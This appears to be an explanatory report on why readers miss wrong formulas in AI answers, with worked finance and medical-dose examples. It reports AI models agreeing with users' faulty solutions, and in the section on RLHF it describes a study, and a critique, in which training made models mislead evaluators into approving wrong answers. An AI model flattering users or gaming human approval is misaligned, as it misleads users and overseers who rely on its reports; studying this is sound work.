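In the experiments that tested only inspection, people examined every formula and found 50% to 60% of the seeded errors. Panko reports similar results for software, where an inspector working alone finds 40% to 60% of errors and a group finds 70% to 80%. In one of Panko's own studies, errors were harder to find in longer formulas. A lay reader who glances at a summary would probably do worse than any of these inspectors.

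The 15% overall rate in the statistics experiment doesn't show whether learners left answers unchecked or checked them and missed the errors. If they were as good as a lone software inspector at noticing errors in the answers they checked, they checked between 25% and 38% of the wrong answers. If they checked every answer, they noticed only 15% of the errors. Learners who check too few answers need a reason to check more often, but those who check and still miss errors need more knowledge or a better way of checking.

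Proofreading research shows a similar pattern with much simpler errors. Proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a nonword, such as "ther" for "there". When the misspelling is itself a word, such as "love" for "live", they catch only about 70%, and they catch far fewer grammatical errors. Unlike "ther", "love" is wrong only in context. The same is true of the simple-interest formula, which is a real formula and is correct for some loans.

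The computer engineering students' accounts of AI errors support the same conclusion, though less directly. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked them for examples of hallucinations they had seen. Wrong or nonexistent sources accounted for nearly a quarter of the 87 comments on specific problems, more than any other category, and invented information came next. A student can expose a fake paper by searching for its title, without knowing anything about the subject.

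But students could describe only the errors they had noticed, so the survey would not include a wrong formula in a homework problem if nobody had caught it. Fake sources may top the list because they are common, easy to catch, or both. Hiray and colleagues, who could compare the credit card answers with worked solutions, found formula errors more often than any other kind.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the kind of error matters with chatbots too. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics experiment, found that shorter responses helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies. A reader who follows the argument can see a logical fallacy in the response itself, but may not see a wrong formula, because every step after it can be logical.

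It is a reasonable guess from related research that lay readers miss formula errors in AI summaries more often than other errors, but none of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would put wrong operations, wrong numbers and invented facts into otherwise similar AI answers and compare how many of each lay readers caught. The spreadsheet research comes closest, but its participants could see the formulas they were working with.

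### Can readers say what is wrong?

Rejecting a wrong answer is easier than correcting it, and students in the Duke survey judged only whether each solution was correct. On the mechanics question, GPT-5.1 chose C, but the right answer was B. A student who believed the answer was A, D or E would also have rejected C, and this would have counted as catching the error. Someone who picked one of the five options at random and rejected any solution with a different answer would have caught the error 80% of the time.

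That person would also have rejected 80% of the correct solutions, whereas the real students rejected only 21%, so most of the students clearly knew some physics. But the two wrong solutions were to questions that GPT-5.1 usually got wrong, and some students may also have found those questions hard. The 92% rejection rate is therefore an upper limit on the share who could have supplied the right answer, and the true share may be much lower.

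A borrower might likewise reject the $6,200 debt figure because a 24% rate seems too high, and conclude that the real total must be lower. A yes-or-no test would count this as catching the formula error, even though the borrower's new figure is further from the correct $6,341.

Panko sorts errors by how easy they are to prove once someone has found them. He calls the easy ones Eureka errors and the hard ones Cassandra errors, after the woman in Greek myth whose accurate prophecies nobody believed. A misquoted interest rate is a Eureka error because the borrower can point to the right number in the agreement. The simple-interest mistake is a Eureka error to a loan officer, who can write out the compounding in one line, but it is closer to a Cassandra error to a borrower who only feels that the total is too low.

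This matters with a chatbot because the borrower may challenge its answer next. Some students Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed had seen models change their answers to agree with users who were wrong. One described a model that reworked a problem to match the student's faulty solution. A borrower who can explain that the interest compounds monthly is likely to get a better answer, but one who says only that the total looks wrong, or suggests the wrong correction, could end up with a new figure that is no more accurate and trust it more because they helped fix it.

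## Why does a wrong formula look right?

A wrong formula often looks right because it resembles the correct one and gives a result about as large as the reader expects. This can fool even people who know the correct formula, and people who never learned it have nothing to compare the wrong one with. Training may add to the problem by rewarding language models for answers that people find convincing, although the main experiment on this has serious flaws.

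### Missing an error despite knowing better

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion or, more generally, a semantic illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) defines it as reading a similar but wrong word as if it were the right one, despite knowing enough to spot the mistake.

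Erickson and Mattson first described the effect in 1981. According to an article in The Conversation, 80% of their participants failed to notice the error but later named Noah correctly. The researchers had warned them that some questions would contain mistakes. Other questions fooled fewer participants, and Büttner gives an average of 52% across the four questions in the experiment.

The illusion is stronger when the wrong word is closely related to the right one. Hardly anyone tries to answer the question if it names Nixon instead of Moses. In a Dutch experiment that Büttner summarizes, people missed 29% of the substitutions when the two names were closely related and 16% when they were less closely related.

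The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and stop once the match is good enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament patriarchs, so people can miss it when one name replaces the other. This is normally a sensible way to read or listen, because everyday speech is full of small slips that don't affect the meaning.

Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't remove it. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the errors were bold and underlined. Some biology students tried to answer when asked how many oxygen atoms go with the two atoms of helium in water.

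Careful readers can also miss errors they know enough to catch. The Conversation describes an experiment in which people judged a story one sentence at a time and caught about 30% of its errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

People also catch fewer errors when they have another task. In one of the experiments in Büttner's table, participants responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions when they only had to look for errors, but to 40% when they also had to answer the questions. This fits the earlier contrast between the engineering students, who judged solutions, and the statistics learners, who were trying to complete practice problems.

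Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people noticed a smaller share of errors when errors were less common, and that people who missed an error were more likely to repeat it later as an answer to a general knowledge question. If this applies to AI summaries, readers would be more likely to miss an error from a tool that is usually reliable.

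### Is a quick answer always a blind one?

Many psychologists have explained the illusion with two kinds of thinking. On this account, "two" comes to mind quickly, only slow, effortful thought can correct it, and people who don't make that effort don't suspect that anything is wrong. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested this account in three experiments and found that it needs revising.

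In the first experiment, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong word. For each question, they had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which made careful thought difficult. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

On the distorted questions, 20% of first answers and 36% of final answers were correct. On the normal questions, the figures were 89% and 92%, so most participants knew the facts. When people's final answer to a distorted question was correct, their first answer had also been correct in 46% of cases on average. This fell to 28% in a second experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern. Some people therefore spot the error at once, but slow thought accounted for about half of the correct final answers in the first experiment and most in the second.

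People who fell for the illusion were also less confident. In the first experiment, their confidence in those quick wrong answers averaged 72%, compared with 90% for quick correct answers to normal questions. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that the right name was active in memory at some level, but they don't claim that people consciously noticed the error. Still, 72% is high, and most readers who felt that sure about an AI summary probably wouldn't check the source.

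The third experiment compared closely related wrong words with less related ones, such as Goliath in place of Moses. With no time limit, people answered 30% of the questions correctly when the wrong word was closely related and 47% when it was less related, so having plenty of time does not solve the problem.

### From wrong names to wrong operations

These experiments changed words rather than calculations, so we can only infer that people miss wrong operations for the same reason. Büttner notes that almost all the research up to 2002 used names. Beucler and colleagues came closer to a formula error with one question, which asked when Germany won the Second World War. The country and the war are right but the relationship between them is wrong, just as a formula error combines the right balance and rate in the wrong way.

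If the inference holds, readers should easily mistake simple interest for compound interest. Both formulas use the balance, the rate and the time, both make the debt grow, and they give the same answer for the first month. Readers should be more likely to notice a formula that divides the balance by the rate, just as they would notice Nixon in place of Noah in a question about the Ark.

Büttner found that people rated the sentences used in this research as significantly different from ordinary writing, so the percentages may not apply even to wrong names in a normal text. Readers in these experiments can also always see the wrong word, whereas a summary that gives only the total does not show the operation.

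### Never having known the rule

Someone who has never heard of Noah can't experience the Moses illusion, because the question contradicts nothing they know. Similarly, a borrower who doesn't know how compounding works hasn't overlooked anything in the $6,200 answer. A distracted accountant might only need a reminder that the interest compounds monthly, but this borrower would also need to learn what compounding does.

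Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when each increase builds on the last. People with a strong form of the bias treat such growth as a straight line, which for a debt is the same as using simple interest. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias in a representative US sample with paid questions. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding altogether.

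Lusardi and Tufano (2015), in *Debt Literacy, Financial Experiences, and Overindebtedness*, asked Americans how long a $1,000 credit card debt would take to double at 20% a year if the borrower paid nothing. Simple interest doubles the debt in five years, while yearly compounding doubles it in just under four. Only about a third chose the correct answer, "less than five years". Not all the others used simple interest, since some chose much longer periods and some said they didn't know.

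Low numeracy, or difficulty using numbers in everyday tasks, is a related problem. In the OECD's 2023 *Survey of Adult Skills*, 34% of US adults scored at the lowest levels of numeracy (Level 1 or below), compared with an average of 25% across the participating OECD countries. People at Level 1 can do basic sums with whole numbers or money but may struggle with tasks that take several steps, such as working out twelve months of compound interest by hand, which takes at least twelve steps.

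A person who is good at arithmetic may still have growth bias and guess too low when asked how a debt grows. Someone who is bad at arithmetic may know from experience that unpaid card debts grow quickly, and so could be suspicious of a low total without being able to calculate the right one.

### Answers of the expected size

People often check a number by asking whether it is roughly what they expected, but expectations can hide an error. In an experiment that Büttner describes, Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle accident. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so a question about burial seemed natural.

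A borrower who owes $5,000 at 24% might expect to owe a little over $6,000 after a year. The wrong answer of $6,200 and the correct answer of $6,341 both fit that expectation, so neither raises doubt. A misplaced decimal point that turned the answer into $62,000 would be obvious, even to someone who knew nothing about interest.

Over longer periods, the same check can favor the wrong answer. After five years, simple interest gives $11,000 and monthly compounding gives $16,405. A borrower who ignores compounding expects about $11,000, so if a chatbot gave both figures, they might well reject the correct one. Checking the size of an answer works only if the expectation comes from the right rule, or if the error is too large for any plausible rule to explain.

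### Fluent prose, visible working and citations

Readers who can't judthe formula can still judge the writing. Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. Fluent language, a clear structure and plausible-looking citations helped hide the problems. The study asked people to rate chatbot answers on many qualities at once, so it doesn't measure how much each cue contributed.

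*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports evaluators' reasons for accepting or rejecting answers, which show that some of these cues influenced them. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, presented as quotations. The evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could check the answer against the original passage, but had only three minutes.

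Evaluators also relied on consistency. They easily rejected an argument that started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the whole argument supported it. This is a particular problem for formula errors, because a calculation that uses the wrong formula can still be consistent, and a reader who follows each step may feel that they have checked it.

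Visible working is still useful because it lets someone who knows about compounding see that the summary left it out, though it probably reassures readers who don't know the rule. Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators had more trouble with hard-to-read computer programs, because they could no longer follow the logic and had to rely on a few test runs.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

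Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate many answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the raters can't tell a wrong formula from a right one, both can get the same score, and any change that makes the answer more persuasive raises that score.

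Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by training small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, they used one reward model built from ratings of similar answers and another built from general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests.

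The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had 10 minutes for each program. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, and how much their approval of all answers rose.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
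|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. Afterward, the evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the models' wrong answers to questions, whereas someone flipping a coin would have accepted half. The evaluators still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier.

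The programming results are the most similar to formula errors. In one example, an evaluator was certain a program was correct because it passed all four tests the evaluator had written, but it passed only 27% of the full set. Simple interest used in place of compound interest would also look right if someone tested it only on a one-month loan.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the questions, the explanations became less convincing and evaluators more often said they were unsure. This suggests that the larger increase came from what the researchers rewarded, not from training itself.

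In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training program for the question task had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models never received the passages at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding correct.

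They then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was a major reason for the original result. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read a long source either.

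The criticism is convincing for the question task, but it doesn't settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and did not rerun the human evaluation, so they did not measure whether people approved more wrong answers from their retrained model. In the programming task, the training program cut off about a third of the problems, which is a less severe flaw. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that ordinary training produces an effect as large as the one in the table.

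The reply also describes a situation common with formula errors. A rater who doesn't know how a lender calculates interest lacks the information to reward the right formula, just as the reward models lacked the passages. The experiment's results may therefore apply more to training with uninformed raters than to training in general. However, none of its tasks involved choosing a financial or medical formula, so it can't show how often this happens with calculations.

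### Which errors are left

If people catch other errors more often than formula errors, formula errors could become a larger share of the errors in AI summaries, even if training never makes a single answer more persuasive.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are invented facts and 40 are formula errors. Suppose also that readers catch 80% of the invented facts, because they can look them up, but only 15% of the formula errors. The 15% comes from the rate at which the statistics learners reported errors of all kinds.

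| Kind of error | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Formula errors | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 46 |

The number of formula errors falls slightly, from 40 to 34. Their share rises from 40% to 74% of the 46 errors left, but only because so many of the invented facts are gone.

The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two detection rates. If readers caught half of the formula errors, in line with the spreadsheet research, the 20 left would make up 63% of the remaining errors. If readers caught 80% of both kinds, formula errors would still make up 40%.

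Suppose the developers fix every error that readers catch, and people ask the new version the same questions. If the detection rates stay the same, readers will catch about 10 of the 12 remaining invented facts and 5 of the 34 remaining formula errors. The number of errors they catch will fall from 54 to about 15, a drop of almost three-quarters, although the number of formula errors has fallen by only 15%. Anyone who judges the model by complaints will therefore overestimate how much it has improved for a borrower who needs the right formula.

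Developers can also train a model on calculations with known answers, much as in the comparison run that rewarded correctness, so they don't have to depend on readers to find errors. This catches a wrong formula when it changes the answer enough to fail the check, but it would miss cases like the one-year loan or the pneumonia score, where the final answer would pass.

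## What can formula errors cost people in personal finance?

A formula error in an AI answer could cost someone tens of thousands of dollars over a working life, but no survey or test has yet traced a measured loss to such an error. Two worked examples show how the loss could happen and why the person might never notice it.

### A fee on an investment

Suppose someone invests $100,000 for 30 years in a fund that grows 7% a year and charges an annual fee of 2% of the balance at the start of the year. The fee cuts the growth rate to 5%, so the investment reaches 100,000 × 1.05³⁰, or about $432,000. Without the fee it would reach about $761,000, so the fee costs about $329,000.

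An AI summary might estimate the cost of a 2% annual fee on a $100,000 investment by multiplying $2,000 by 30 years to get $60,000. The inputs and arithmetic are right, but the formula treats the fee as a flat charge. The fee actually grows with the balance, so the fund collects about $133,000 over that time. The investor also loses the $196,000 the fees would have earned if they had stayed invested.

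| Years | Balance without the fee | Balance with the fee | Real cost of the fee | Cost from the wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $107,000 | $105,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $197,000 | $163,000 | $34,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $387,000 | $265,000 | $122,000 | $40,000 |
| 30 | $761,000 | $432,000 | $329,000 | $60,000 |

This error distorts comparisons between ways of paying for investment help. Suppose an adviser offers the same portfolio for either 2% a year or a flat $3,000 a year, taken from the investment. Multiplying the first year's fee by 30 gives $60,000 for the percentage fee and $90,000 for the flat fee, so the percentage fee looks $30,000 cheaper. But the investor would end up with about $478,000 under the flat fee, $46,000 more than under the percentage fee.

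The investor might never find out. Account statements show the balance after fees, not what it would have been with different fees. Someone who relied on the $60,000 figure would expect about $701,000 at retirement but have $432,000. Because real returns vary from year to year, they could easily blame the markets for the difference. The many people who underestimate compound growth would also have little reason to question the $60,000.

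### A tax bill

Suppose a country taxes the first $10,000 of income at 10% and anything above that at 20%. Someone who earns $12,000 owes $1,000 on the first part and $400 on the rest, or $1,400 in total. A summary that applies the top rate to the whole income gives $2,400.

An error in a tax formula can discourage someone from earning more. A person with an income of $10,000 keeps $9,000 after tax. If they take on $1,000 of extra work, only that $1,000 is taxed at 20%, so they keep $9,800 in total. The wrong formula applies the 20% rate to all $11,000 and leaves $8,800, so the extra work seems to cost them $200.

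People who take the work anyway will discover the mistake from a payslip or a tax bill, probably within a year. Those who turn it down will never get a tax bill for the income they didn't earn, so nothing will correct the mistake, and they could lose $800 a year for as long as they keep refusing.

### The Saturn test

For *Artificial Authority* (September 2026), Saturn asked 18 AI models 121 questions about topics such as pensions, tax and debt, running each question five times. On average, the models gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time, excluding one retired model.

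*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study in which an answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, so formula errors can't explain the failures there. On hard questions, which involved several tax rules and precise figures, they passed only 12% of the time. Formula errors may explain part of that drop, but hard questions also required more details, which the models could omit.

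Randall reports the share of failures that each of four types accounts for. The table's last column converts these into shares of all answers, assuming each failed answer has one label.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
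| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Formula errors would mostly fall under "everything else", which also includes wrong facts and arithmetic slips. If so, formula errors were the main problem in at most about 21% of answers, and possibly far fewer.

The most expensive mistake that Saturn publicized came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model that failed 82% of the time. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes it as a mistake on pension tax rules that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. The description leaves out what the model did, so this may or may not have been a formula error. Using an old contribution limit, for example, would be an input error. The question came from a test and nobody acted on the answer, so nobody lost the £17,500.

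Another mistake was closer to a formula error, although it involved no calculation. Some models told people in debt to pay off their highest-interest debts first. That is a sensible way to reduce interest, but it is the wrong rule for someone behind on rent or council tax (a local property tax), who could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Claude also invented a rule that graduates could stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad.

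Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. It sells AI tools to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for customers, and its chief executive wants the UK's financial regulator to regulate AI advice. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Saturn chose both the questions and the marking rules. The consumer group Which?, which doesn't sell to advice firms, also found repeated factual errors in every AI tool it tested. One was an input error, a wrong figure for the ISA allowance, which is the yearly limit on deposits into a type of tax-free account.

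### A survey of losses

The best-known figure for real losses comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, an online platform for professional services. In the survey, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com too has a commercial interest, since its chief executive urged businesses to adopt "human-validated AI" in an earlier press release, *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI*.

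The survey can't identify formula errors because it included no question about how people lost the money. In the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), respondents also decided for themselves what counted as bad advice. 22% said they used AI for advice on buying stocks, and 21% said they were buying cryptocurrencies that AI had suggested, so some of the losses may be ordinary market losses that followed reasonable advice.

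The 19% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. If both figures cover the same people and period, 95% of those who acted on the advice lost money, which is implausible. The 19% may refer only to people who took AI advice. Kessel (2025) describes it that way in the headline, *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, but applies it to all Americans in the text. If the headline is right, only about 4% of adults lost money.

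A later survey suggests that the lower figure is more realistic. El Issa, in *Data*, reports on a Harris Poll of 2,003 US adults for the personal finance site NerdWallet in June 2026. In that poll, 26% had asked a chatbot about their finances, 27% of those had acted on its advice, and 29% of those who acted said it had hurt them the last time they did so. Multiplied together, these percentages come to about 2% of adults. Of those who acted, 39% said the advice had helped, and the rest said it had made no difference. But only about 134 people had acted on the advice, so these percentages are imprecise.

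Pawan Jain, a finance professor, argues in Currency's *When AI gets your money wrong* (2026) that Pearl's 19% is probably too low, because people can report only the losses they notice. Neither survey would count the investor who chose the percentage fee or the worker who turned down extra hours. But the survey may also have counted losses that bad advice didn't cause, so 19% is not necessarily too low overall.

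### How a wrong formula spreads through a spreadsheet

A formula error can do more damage in a spreadsheet, because one person may copy it many times. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a formula to calculate each worker's tax under the two rates above. The chatbot gives a formula that multiplies a worker's whole income by 20% if the worker earns more than $10,000.

The bookkeeper enters this formula in the first row and copies it down for 40 workers. Each copy uses the income in its own row but performs the same operation. If 10 workers earn $8,000 and 30 earn $12,000, the firm withholds $1,000 too much from each of the 30 higher earners, or $30,000 in total. If the bookkeeper had mistyped one income, only that worker's tax would be wrong.

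Checking the first row might not help. If the worker in that row earns $8,000, the right and wrong formulas both give $800. Excel can flag a formula that differs from its neighbors, but here all the formulas match. The error carries into any total or budget that uses the tax column, and into next year's accounts if the bookkeeper reuses the file.

Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, also warn that an error in an AI-generated formula may be repeated wherever someone reuses the formula. They classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Formula and logic errors were the largest group, with 35 cases. In one, a 2012 JPMorgan risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the bank's risk look smaller than it was. Dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average halves the result.

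Spreadsheet errors can also last for years. In South Africa, a pension fund reportedly overpaid departing members for several years because an actuary had typed a fixed value into a spreadsheet where a formula belonged. In Gallatin County, an unnoticed error caused taxpayers to overpay by $8.5 million.

Thorne and Collins drew mostly on press reports, so their collection contains more severe cases than a typical sample. They discuss AI-written formulas as a future risk and don't blame AI for any of these losses. The cases show what a wrong formula can do once an organization relies on it, but not how often AI supplies one.

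### What people would have done without AI

The cost of a wrong answer also depends on what the person would have done without it. Most would not have asked a professional. In a Gallup poll of US adults who had sought financial advice in the past year, 73% had done their own research online, about a third had used a professional adviser, and about a fifth had used AI (Fortune, 2026).

People can also lose money by relying on their own online research. 401(k) Specialist's *Online Financial Advice Could Come with Hidden Costs* describes a survey in which 39% of respondents said they had lost $250 or more because of bad advice online. The CFP Board, which ran the survey, certifies human financial planners, so it has a commercial interest too. The survey's wording differs too much from Pearl's to tell whether chatbots are better or worse than a web search.

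Some people would have made the same formula error themselves. Suppose 100 borrowers assume their card debt grows by simple interest and ask a chatbot that makes this error 20% of the time, which is within the range estimated from the credit card study. Eighty get a better figure than their own. The other 20 get the figure they would have reached anyway, but they may now be more confident in it and less likely to ask anyone else. Jain considers this the main danger, because a confident answer can stop someone from calling a professional.

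Chatbots also seem to handle the basics well. Jain says they are good at routine topics, including how compound interest works. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on saving and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the results of following its advice for life. Compared with what they were already doing, respondents would have built up larger savings and put more money into diversified stock funds, with less in stocks as they aged.

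The advice was weaker on less routine problems. It let the mix of investments drift over time, according to MIT Sloan. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that after a job loss, the AI didn't tell people to use their emergency savings, and it suggested spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh.

Choukhmane and colleagues studied the quality of advice, not the accuracy of individual calculations, so their results don't conflict with Saturn's. A chatbot could correctly tell someone to choose a diversified fund but miscalculate the cost of its fee. A person who starts saving because of a chatbot could still gain more than they lose to an occasional formula error.

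Some evidence suggests that people who use AI save more. In a study described by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, workers who had used AI tools for advice were 75% more likely to be saving for retirement than workers who had sought no advice. But people who already want to save may be more likely to seek advice, and the study didn't separate chatbots from automated investment services.

### Why no loss has been traced to a formula error

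Accountants may be better placed than their clients to notice a loss from a wrong formula. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that in a December 2025 survey by the accounting software firm Dext, half of 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers knew of businesses that had lost money by following AI advice. The losses included overpaid tax, missed allowances and fines. The top-rate formula would cause overpaid tax, but so would a wrong income figure or a missed deduction. Several accountants may also have known about the same business.

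To trace a loss to a formula error, a researcher would need the AI's original answer, the correct calculation and good evidence that the person would have decided differently with the right figure. The tax office may eventually give someone who overpaid the correct calculation. The investor with the 2% fee would have to work it out themselves, and they have no reason to do so unless they suspect the $60,000 figure is wrong.

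## What harm can formula errors do in medicine?

A formula error in an AI summary could double a child's dose of medicine, or make a 9% chance of illness look like 90%. Dosing mistakes by doctors, nurses and parents have injured and killed patients, but no public report has traced an injury to a formula error in an AI summary.

### A daily dose given twice

Suppose a doctor prescribes a hypothetical medicine at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, split into two equal doses. A child who weighs 12 kg needs 40 × 12 = 480 mg a day, or 240 mg per dose. A parent asks a chatbot how much to give at each dose, and it answers 480 mg. The weight, the 40 mg and the multiplication are correct, but the chatbot has treated the daily amount as a single dose. If the parent follows the answer, the child gets 960 mg a day, twice the right amount.

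The same error is worse for medicines that people take more often. With four doses a day, the child would get four times the right amount. The parent may not notice either error, because the arithmetic is correct (40 × 12 = 480) and most parents don't know the normal dose of an unfamiliar medicine.

The opposite mistake leads to an underdose. *Pharmacists’ Approach to Optimise Safe Medication Use in Paediatric Patients* warns that some references list an amount per dose and others an amount per day. In its example, a 4.2 kg infant needs 30 mg per kilogram per dose every eight hours, or 126 mg each time. Someone who read 30 mg per kilogram as the daily amount and divided it by three would give only 42 mg each time. If the medicine were an antibiotic, the infection might get worse while the parent believed the child was being treated.

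### A positive test result

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have. The test finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people.

| Result | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| Negative | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 981 people with a positive result, 90 are ill, so a positive result means about a 9% chance of illness. A summary that gives 90% divides the 90 by the 100 people who are ill instead of the 981 who tested positive. That figure is the chance that an ill person tests positive, but the patient wanted to know the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

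The wrong formula is nearly right when half of the people tested are ill, because a positive result then means a 91% chance of illness. So 90% is a reasonable answer for someone whose symptoms already make the disease about 50% likely, but it is far too high for someone who was tested in routine screening.

The harm from this error depends on what patients do next. Those who believe they are 90% likely to be ill may spend weeks in fear or push for treatment they don't need. If they go back to a doctor who orders a second, independent test of the same quality, 91% of the healthy ones will test negative, and the error will probably do little lasting damage. The correct answer carries a smaller risk. Patients may think 9% is low enough to ignore, although it is nine times their chance of being ill before the test.

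### What dosing mistakes have done to patients

Medication errors cause a lot of harm even without AI. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites estimates that preventable harm from medicines affects about 5% of patients, and that more than a quarter of these events are severe or life-threatening. Estimates of annual deaths from medication errors in the UK's National Health Service range from 1,700 to 22,000. These figures cover many kinds of error, including wrong medicines and missed doses, so they can't show how many patients have been harmed by miscalculated doses.

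Children are at particular risk because doctors often have to calculate their doses from weight. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* describes a UK review of 81 medication incidents between 1993 and 2000, which involved at least 1,144 children and at least 29 deaths. The most common type of error was a wrong dose.

Some wrong doses come from arithmetic slips, such as misplaced decimal points, and others from using the rule for a different situation. For example, a child who needs adrenaline during resuscitation should get 0.1 mL per kilogram of a weak solution into a vein, or 0.01 mL per kilogram of a solution ten times as strong into a muscle. Both doses contain the same amount of adrenaline, so someone who uses the larger volume with the stronger solution gives ten times the right dose, which can be fatal.

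*Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* found a similar problem at a hospital in Mexico. Staff calculated full chemotherapy doses for four children who should have had reduced ones because they were under a year old or weighed less than 10 kg. This is very close to a formula error, since staff can do the arithmetic for a full dose correctly and still get the wrong dose for that child.

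Parents and patients also make mistakes at home. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which 84.4% of caregivers made a dosing error, with much higher odds when the instructions used teaspoons instead of milliliters. It also cites about 100,000 insulin-related emergency visits a year in the United States. Many of these cases probably involve errors in measuring or timing rather than calculation, but they show that patients at home have little protection once a dose is wrong.

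### Which checks stop a wrong dose?

A pharmacist can catch the 480 mg dose by looking up the medicine and recalculating from the child's weight. This works because the pharmacist checks the rule as well as the multiplication. *Pharmacists' Approach* recommends a daily review of children's prescriptions for this reason.

*Pharmacologic Stewardship in a Rural Community Pharmacy* reports errors in 145 of 1,318 prescriptions, or about 11%. The errors included 47 overdoses, 9 underdoses and 12 cases of the wrong number of doses a day. These counts don't separate formula errors from other causes of a wrong dose.

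Hospital nurses also check a dose against the patient's chart before giving it. For high-risk medicines, a second nurse may calculate the dose independently. This is good at catching slips, but it will miss the error if both nurses forget to divide the daily amount and get 480 mg.

A calculator also can't detect a wrong formula, though it can prevent large arithmetic errors. In *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin*, people calculated doses of phenytoin, a seizure medicine, at 18 mg per kilogram. Without a calculator, 9.3% of their answers were off by more than 10%, compared with 0.66% with one.

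Clinicians can get wrong doses from AI too. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, that found errors, including a dangerously high dose. A wrong formula or a misread number could produce such a dose. A clinician who knows the usual range might notice the mistake before the patient takes the drug.

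### When a patient acts alone

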